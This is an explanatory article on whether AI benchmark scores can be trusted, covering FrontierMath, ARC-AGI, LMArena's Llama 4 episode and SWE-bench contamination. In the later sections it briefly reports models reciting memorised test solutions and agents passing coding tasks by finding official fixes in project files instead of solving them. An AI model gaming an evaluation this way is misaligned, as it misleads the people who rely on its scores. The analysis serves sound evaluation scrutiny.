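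Epoch AI's published results offer some reassurance. xAI paid for the test of its model Grok 4, without a non-disclosure agreement, and Epoch AI published a Tier 4 score of 2%. That score may have been too low, because 8 of the 48 attempts had network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally marked such attempts wrong.

### Testing in 2026 and the latest scores

Epoch AI now sometimes tests models before release, as it did with GPT-5.4. In its standard prompt, Epoch tells the model about the million-token limit and requires it to answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. Outsiders can read complete records of the runs on the public sample problems. These records show the settings in far more detail than a company's announcement usually does.

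Some runs depart from the standard procedure. When GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in January 2026, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, had no limit on tokens or model calls. It solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI typed in the questions and collected the answers itself, and the developers could not see either during the test, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). This procedure is good evidence that Google DeepMind did not interfere, but the score is a poor basis for ranking the system against models that ran under a limit.

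A 2026 audit then found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had previously known of uncorrected errors in 2% and assumed a rate of 10% as a precaution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338. Secrecy probably helped the errors survive, since thousands of mathematicians would have examined a public test. OpenAI paid for the audit, but there is no sign that the corrections favoured its models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, rankings stayed similar, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place.

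The highest score came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4. The Next Web (2026) gives a more precise figure of 97.6%, up from 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Who ran or published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, before release | Over 25% | – | OpenAI ran it |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | About 10% | – | Epoch AI ran it |
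| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Epoch AI ran it |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI ran it |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | Epoch AI ran it, without limits |
| June 2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Epoch AI published it |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | OpenAI published it |

Scores from before and after June 2026 are not comparable, because a model could lose points on the old version for correct answers. The o3 figures are now only of historical interest. Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems left, and a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of them, so the test has almost no room to measure further progress.

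### What held-out questions can catch

If a company's model has memorised answers, it should do better on the questions the company has than on the ones it lacks. Epoch AI has published this comparison for at least three OpenAI models. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI did not have. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 50% of those it had never received, and Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro also did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the others. In Tiers 1 to 3 it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither GPT-5.4 Pro difference statistically significant.

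A set this small can rule out only a large advantage. In Tiers 1 to 3 there were 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, so the standard error of the difference, its typical size from chance alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{237}+\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{53}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points. By the usual standard, a gap has to reach about 15 points before it counts as significant. If OpenAI's access had truly been worth ten points, this comparison would have missed it about three times out of four.

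The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally hard. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access to the others. Epoch AI could test for this with models from Google or Anthropic, which have had access to neither group. If those models do better on the held-out problems by an even larger margin than OpenAI's models do, OpenAI's access probably did help. The issue mostly disappears for near-perfect scores. At least 13 of the held-out Tier 4 problems must have survived the June corrections, so a system that solves 40 of the 41 has missed at most one of them.

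Holding out questions does not prevent a model from finding the answers elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the paper existed. Epoch AI allows web searches, so the model followed the rules, but its solution did not show the ability the author had meant to test.

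#### Questions that pass through the company's servers

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so Epoch AI can't test them without sending the developers its questions, even though the mathematicians could not email a problem to a colleague. A developer that logs the test has the questions and its own model's attempts. It doesn't get the official answers, but its staff or a stronger model might work them out, and its next model could train on the result. Strictly speaking, a question is held out only the first time a company's model sees it, unless the company keeps no record.

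There is no evidence that any company has searched its logs for FrontierMath questions. One commenter in the LessWrong thread put the odds against OpenAI doing so at no less than two to one, citing bad publicity, internal privacy rules and the risk of whistleblowers. Some companies offer a service that stores no customer data, but a tester has to trust the company's claim.

Open-weight models avoid the problem because a tester can run them elsewhere. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, "for data security", but so many requests failed that it used a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. For a closed model, the only sure protection is to refuse to test it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, refused to test Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation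 would not let its private questions fall under Anthropic's data-retention requirement, whereas Epoch AI published FrontierMath scores for the same model.

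## ARC-AGI: scores verified by the test's owner

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that refused to test Claude Fable 5, writes and owns the ARC-AGI questions and runs companies' models on them. This avoids two weaknesses of OpenAI's FrontierMath claim, because no AI company holds the answers and the foundation produces the verified score itself.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the puzzles to test whether a system can learn something new instead of recalling its training. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn anything people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

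ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with the median person who completed the same level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on this measure.

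### How the foundation verifies a score

Each version has public tasks and two hidden sets, one semi-private and one private. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which has 100 tasks in ARC-AGI-1, 120 in ARC-AGI-2 and 55 games in ARC-AGI-3. It keeps the private set, which only a few trusted people can see, for a yearly contest in which programs run without internet access.

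Scores can be much lower on hidden tasks than on public ones. A program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

The testing policy published by ARC Prize sets out the procedure for a commercial model:

1. The foundation decides which models to test. A company's online service must normally earn more than $10 million a month.
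2. The company agrees to retain none of the data from the test.
3. Staff write a public settings file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limit, then run the model with open-source testing code. Web search and other tools are off unless the file states otherwise.
4. The model takes the semi-private test once, at a cost of no more than $10,000. The foundation does not average several runs.
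5. The foundation publishes the score and the cost at list prices within 30 days, counting from the end of the test or, for an unreleased model, from its release. It also publishes the model's outputs on the public tasks, and for ARC-AGI-3 it adds replays of the games.

Only a score from this process counts as verified and may carry the foundation's badge. Researchers can submit other systems to a community leaderboard, but the foundation does not display the scores they report because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard*, "self-reported scores are untrustworthy by design".

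### The o3 that took the test and the o3 that went on sale

In December 2024 the foundation verified two scores for a preview of OpenAI's o3 and presented them in the livestream where OpenAI announced its FrontierMath result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) states that the foundation tested two levels of computing power "at OpenAI's direction". The higher level was about 172 times the lower one.

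| | Lower computing power | Higher computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task, as estimated in May 2025 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost per task, as estimated in December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

The scores have not changed since, but the reported costs have, because o3 had no price when it took the test. In March 2025 the foundation replaced its original estimate with one based on the prices of OpenAI's o1-pro model, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro prices. One row of its report seems not to have been updated the second time. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) recorded the original estimate for the lower-power run on the 400 public tasks as $6,677. The report now gives $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens, although its other rows use $80. At $80 the run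 would have cost about $8,900.

These revisions matter because the leaderboard had a $10,000 spending limit, and the foundation gave the 75.7% score first place for staying within it. Whether the score qualified depended on a price that OpenAI had not yet set. At the $200 per task estimated in May 2025, the 100 tasks would have cost $20,000, twice the limit.

OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks. This was legitimate, since the foundation publishes those tasks so that systems can learn the format. But it is unclear how much of the score came from practice on similar puzzles, and the foundation said it had not tested a version without that training. The foundation had no other details of the training, and could only speculate about how o3 turned 1,024 samples into an answer.

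When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the model the foundation had tested. Chollet and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the released version, at its medium reasoning level, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on the new test their paper introduced. The score fell from 76% to 53% because the model and its settings were different, and from 53% to 3% because the puzzles were harder. The December scores were accurate, but they were for a system that customers never got, and the model released later had the same name.

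### GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% or 70.3%

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a "provider adapter", a test setup that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for the model. It scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) had given its score as 79% in November.

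| Model | Provider adapter | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.9% | 62.7% |

In the verified scores, OpenAI's model leads by about two points with adapters and trails by about eleven without them. The two-point lead may be due to chance, since the foundation runs each test once. GPT-6 Astra's six adapter runs, at different levels of reasoning effort, ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the best score did not come from the highest effort. On the standard setup, the same model scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, a result strange enough to warrant a second run.

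The foundation promised in September to label every ARC-AGI-3 score with its setup. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, has a single column for the test, without setup labels. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, a standard score from July, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, an adapter score. Fable 5.2's 97.72% must also be an adapter score, since its standard score is much lower.

Journalists had already made this mistake when GPT-6 Astra came out. A widely shared comparison set its 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own launch coverage made the same comparison, and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%. The article also says that OpenAI's draft for the press put the score at 98.6%, while the live post had 99.99%. The draft figure matches the foundation's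 result at maximum effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to its best verified run.

#### Why the setup makes such a difference

In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard setup, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each turn. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

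OpenAI reran the public games, this time letting the model keep its reasoning and having the software summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself on public tasks, but the foundation later found a larger effect with GPT-6 Astra on hidden tasks.

The case for adapters is that they show what the model can do for a customer. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses the same settings in its own products, and any developer can switch them on. A standard score can badly understate what a model can do. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used software built by Nvidia. A government that relied on July's verified figure would have greatly underestimated Opus 5.

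According to The Decoder, the foundation told OpenAI that a standard approach without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. With adapters, a higher score may reflect one company's better memory software instead of a better model. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup, where the model gets all the information it needs and must decide what to write down.

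That argument assumes that a common interface disadvantages every model equally, which may not be true. A model trained to rely on its stored reasoning loses more when the software deletes that reasoning than a model trained to take good notes, so Fable 5.2's lead could partly reflect how well Anthropic's training suits the interface. The adapter score is the better guide for choosing a product or assessing a danger. The standard score is more useful, though imperfect, for judging how much of the ability lies in the model itself.

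#### Cost limits

The foundation no longer keeps to its $10,000 cost limit. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, lists twelve runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791. Yet the policy still contains the limit, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still state that only systems under $10,000 appear.

Enforcing the $10,000 limit would have changed the scores, because the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, so if the spending was spread evenly over the games, the limit would have stopped it just after halfway. The foundation knew of the problem by June, when a run of Claude Opus 4.8 also went over, and it announced a maximum cost per game, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Publishing the expensive runs was probably right, since readers can see what each one cost, but the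 written policy should match what the foundation does.

### What the foundation's word depends on

#### Money and access

The foundation is funded by donations, some from AI companies, and accepts free computing from the companies it tests. It discloses its donors and promises that they cannot influence its methods or timing or see hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. Three outside academics review the policy but not each result.

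Free computing matters because testing is expensive. GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs cost about $358,000 at list prices, and the o3 preview's runs cost more than $1.2 million at the later prices. The foundation does not say who covered these costs, but it calls itself a small nonprofit, so OpenAI presumably covered much of them.

ARC Prize also needs companies' cooperation to test models before release. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that it ran ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level because of the "short testing window". A foundation known for publishing unflattering results might get a shorter window next time, or none. So far there is little sign that this worry has softened its reports. On launch day it published GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% beside the 99.9%, and it refused to call the model AGI. But OpenAI's launch post included an endorsement from the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, who called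 Astra "the best model we've ever tested". Supplying praise for a company's advertising makes the foundation's neutrality harder to believe, even if the praise is deserved.

The publication rule also has a gap. For an unreleased model, the 30 days begin at release, so the policy sets no deadline for publishing the score of a model the company never releases. A company could in principle have several candidates tested and release the one that scored best. The policy discourages this with a rule against using the test as a development tool, but it does not require the foundation to publish how many candidates it tested.

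#### Keeping the questions secret

The foundation calls its main test set "semi-private" because the questions pass through the companies' servers, and it acknowledges that some may leak over time. Like Epoch AI, it has to trust a company's promise not to keep the data. When it refused to test Claude Fable 5 in June, it offered to publish scores later if it could run the test without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The results table now includes Fable 5's scores on the two older tests, so the two sides presumably agreed on a way to run them.

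As a second defence, the foundation tracks the difference between a model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. Companies can train on the public tasks, so models should score higher on them. If the difference shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the difference also shrinks as models improve, and it almost disappears as scores approach 100%.

The yearly contest provides better reassurance that high scores need not come from leaked tasks. The 2026 winner, Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, which no AI company's servers have received. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Fields Model can run offline, and its code is public. If an open system can score that high on the private tasks, it is easy to believe that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the semi-private tasks without a leak.

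#### A test that lasts six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in early September, and its successor reached 100% in November, about eight months after the launch. Chollet had expected the test to last about a year, according to a post of his that a commenter copied to Hacker News.

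Part of that rise came from the move to adapters. On the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.50% to 81.2%. Those two scores are not perfectly comparable either, because in June the foundation reworded the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward.

Models have also come close to the maximum score on the earlier tests. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best verified commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models in the foundation's table share the top score of 98.5%.

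A new version gives models room to improve and replaces questions that may have leaked. But it needs new puzzles and new human testers, and the foundation plans about one version a year. ARC-AGI-3 was nearly saturated after six months, and the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 is the only one of the foundation's tests on which the leading models' scores can still differ much.

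## Llama 4 and coding tests: when leaderboard scores mislead

LMArena, probably the most quoted AI leaderboard of 2025, uses questions written by its users rather than a secret set. A visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and is now a company called Arena. By about its second anniversary, it had collected more than three million votes on over 400 public models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

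Simple win rates would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. It gives each AI model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Ignoring ties, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

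where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the votes, and one with a lead of 10 points only 51%. The two models need not have met. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the method places A above C.

People voting on LMArena may prefer an answer for its length or cheerful tone, so LMArena offers a second ranking with "style control", which adjusts for length and formatting.

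### A score from a different Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted the model with a score of 1417 on LMArena, earned by "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), but it was not the one Meta released.

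People who tried Maverick elsewhere soon found that it did worse than its rank suggested. On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoticons. LMArena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the released version.

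| Ranking | Version of Maverick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, 7 April 2025 | Experimental | 2nd |
| LMArena with style control, 7 April 2025 | Experimental | 5th |
| LMArena, 12 April 2025 | Released | 32nd |
| Epoch AI's index, at release | Released | 15th of 101 |

Meta advertised Maverick with another model's score, but Maverick was a decent model, and the 32nd place probably understates the released model's quality. The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list, and that the gaps between models were often tiny. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which uses an index of many tests instead of votes.

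Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that the services running Llama 4 needed several days to get their versions working properly. He also strongly denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Neither statement explains why the model on the leaderboard differed from the one available for download. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had little reason to protect Meta, but Meta's own announcement supports his account, at least for LMArena.

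LMArena shares the blame because it listed the experimental version. LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, had announced in March 2024 that the public leaderboard would include only models that outsiders could use.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. Arena can enforce this most easily for a model like Maverick, which it can download and compare. With a closed model, both versions run on the company's servers, so Arena would have to notice a change in the answers or the votes.

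The April 2026 rules also let a company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A company could use it to ask for longer and friendlier answers without changing the model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which is undated but apparently later, no longer includes that permission.

### Choosing among 27 versions

Llama 4 was also the extreme case in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a study of how companies used LMArena before releasing a model. The study examined two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under anonymous labels. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in March alone, and another 16 on the image leaderboard.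 Google had 10. Companies received their scores privately and could choose which to publish.

This resembles best-of-n selection among answers, except that a system can repeat that selection for every customer. When a company picks a model by its score, part of that score may be luck that won't recur when customers use the model.

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$. Each measured score contains a random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes, and the standard deviation of that error is $\sigma$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single error stays below $z$ standard deviations, then the chance that all 27 do is $\Phi(z)^{27}$. The value of $z$ that the highest error exceeds half the time follows from

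$$\Phi(z)^{27} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Phi(z) \approx 0.975 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z \approx 1.95$$

The average is slightly higher than this midpoint:

$$E[\text{best of 27}] \approx \mu + 2.0\,\sigma$$

We can roughly estimate $\sigma$ from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who submitted the same small model to LMArena twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, $\sigma$ is about 11 points, and a company that entered 27 copies of one model could expect its best score to be about 21 points too high. By the formula for votes, a 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes. But it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard, since four other models fell within the 17-point gap between the two copies.

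#### LMArena's answer

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but reporting only the best of several noisy scores still inflates the result on average.

LMArena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated a company testing versions of varying quality. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 elsewhere. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

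New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a version gained 21 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and then collected 2,000 more, only a third of its votes would be from that lucky first batch, so its expected advantage would fall to 7 points. But companies quote scores on launch day, before the new votes have come in.

New votes cannot remove real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If that gap was real, choosing the higher scorer would give a lasting advantage with LMArena's voters. LMArena considers this a service because it helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company then releases the winner and its customers want the same things as the voters. Meta did not release its experimental version, so this defense does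 not apply to its claim.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from users' votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they replaced 70% of a model's training examples with LMArena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is not firm evidence about human votes. It also disputed an estimate that open models got under 9% of the data, putting the share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The paper counts 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those that only publish their weights, which together come close to LMArena's figure.

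Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of their models seemed to receive too few votes. Their motives may have influenced what they chose to count, though they don't affect the arithmetic.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those from private tests, and suggested limiting each company to three private versions at a time. LMArena instead marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes, which removes most of the luck from the score. Companies may still test several versions and see the results privately, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score came from the only version tested or the best of forty.

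### SWE-bench Verified: 18 months as the standard coding test

A leaderboard can mislead even if every company enters the right model and runs it once, because the test itself may be faulty. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model writes a change to the code, which must pass all the hidden tests. These check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

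Some SWE-bench tasks were impossible, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to each, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. "Verified" refers to this review of the tasks, not to any check of the scores companies report.

AI companies came to cite SWE-bench Verified scores regularly when launching products. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, traces the scores from OpenAI's and Anthropic's release notes into sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The test also mattered for safety assessment at OpenAI, whose *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for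 autonomy in its safety framework. A faulty test could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it was.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

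- In 35.5%, the hidden tests insisted on details that the task never mentioned. One looked for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair with any other function name failed.
- In 18.8%, they checked for extra work. The original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, for example, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who did exactly what each description asked might never score much above 84%. The best models were already at 81%, so most of the remaining marks depended on guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required.

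OpenAI found good evidence that models remembered some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this setting in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three companies' models about every task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and its fix from little more than the identification number. OpenAI published these as examples without counting the contaminated tasks, so nobody can correct past scores for the effect.

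OpenAI may have had a commercial reason as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models. But OpenAI found the first signs of contamination in its own models, and it published enough detail about individual tasks for others to check the examples.

#### The replacement lasted five months

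OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a second audit found faults in 200 tasks when AI agents did most of the checking and in 249 when engineers did it. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

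If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Others have tests so strict that a pass may reflect a lucky guess or a remembered solution. A model with a high score may be very good at programming, but the score is poor evidence of how good it is.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

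Jatin Ganhotra proposes a simple norm: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". In practice, a published score would come with:

- what human reviewers found in the test and which tasks they removed;
- unstated details that the hidden tests require;
- measures against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the test, where there is one.

He would apply this to companies' internal tests too. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing how it had built or checked the test or giving scores for other companies' models. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks.

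The second score is probably the most useful item on the list, because a buyer who sees 80% on the full test and 60% on the clean part can understand the warning without technical training. The proposal's main problem is cost. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. A university group that maintains a free test can hardly pay for that, though the AI agents found most of what the engineers found and should make later audits cheaper.

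An audit of the test also misses problems that occur during a run. An agent that finds the official fix in the project's files gets the same score as one that repairs the bug. To tell the two apart, Shao and colleagues need a record of every file the agent opened and every command it ran. On one science benchmark, they found evidence of shortcuts in 67% of the runs they audited. A good audit trail would therefore include run records and the name of the exact model tested, a detail Meta's readers lacked.

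### Running the tests again

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Epoch AI run models themselves instead of collecting companies' figures. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes using the same test setup for every model, as Epoch AI usually does on FrontierMath, so that no company can choose the conditions that suit it best.

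The tester's choices can still affect a score as much as the model does. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis gave Llama 4 Scout, a smaller relative of Maverick, 36 points on an index of seven tests. It then began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", and Scout rose to 43 while Maverick rose from 49 to 50. Scout gained seven points without any improvement in the model, and that gain was larger than the gap between Maverick and DeepSeek's leading model on the original index.

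An independent score lower than the company's does not by itself show that the company exaggerated. The company and the independent tester may have used different versions of the model, different settings or different problems, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did with o3 on FrontierMath.

AI companies provide much of the money for outside testing of their own models. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among LMArena's model evaluation customers. Epoch AI also takes some payments of this kind.

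Independent testers can download open-weight models or pay for access to commercial ones, but they can test an unreleased model only if the company invites them. Outsiders noticed the problem with Llama 4 within two days because Maverick was free to download. They could not repeat the run that scored 1417 because they did not have the experimental version. If Meta had kept both versions private, outsiders would have had nothing to compare. Testers also need access to the test itself. Only OpenAI can run Expert-SWE, so outsiders cannot check GPT-5.5's score on it, even though they can pay to use the model.

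Early tests of an open model can also mislead because many testers use it through another company's servers. Al-Dahle's complaint about faulty installations may well have been true of some of those servers. A low score in the first week can reflect a problem with the hosting service, so a second run a few weeks later is worth the expense.

### When an AI company writes the exam

OpenAI selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified while competing on it, and other AI companies write tests too. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 easy questions in 136 groups of four. It checks whether a model answers simple questions correctly every time, even when they are repeated or slightly reworded. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) lists Demis Hassabis, the company's head, among the project's sponsors, and the team used Google's Gemini model to help check the questions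 and analyse the results.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Google's exam and was right every time on 92.4% of the question groups, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Another OpenAI model was second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third. This ranking is good evidence that Google did not rig the exam to win, but weaker evidence that the exam is neutral, since Google chose which simple skills to test and its model might have finished lower on an exam written by someone else.

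Later results will need more care because Google can see all the questions, while other developers can see only the 112 it has published. If a future Gemini takes first place, readers will have to trust that its developers did not use the private questions their colleagues wrote. Google could remove most of that doubt by having an outside body hold a new set of questions that Google's staff have never seen.

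## Claimed mathematical discoveries and proofs checked by computer

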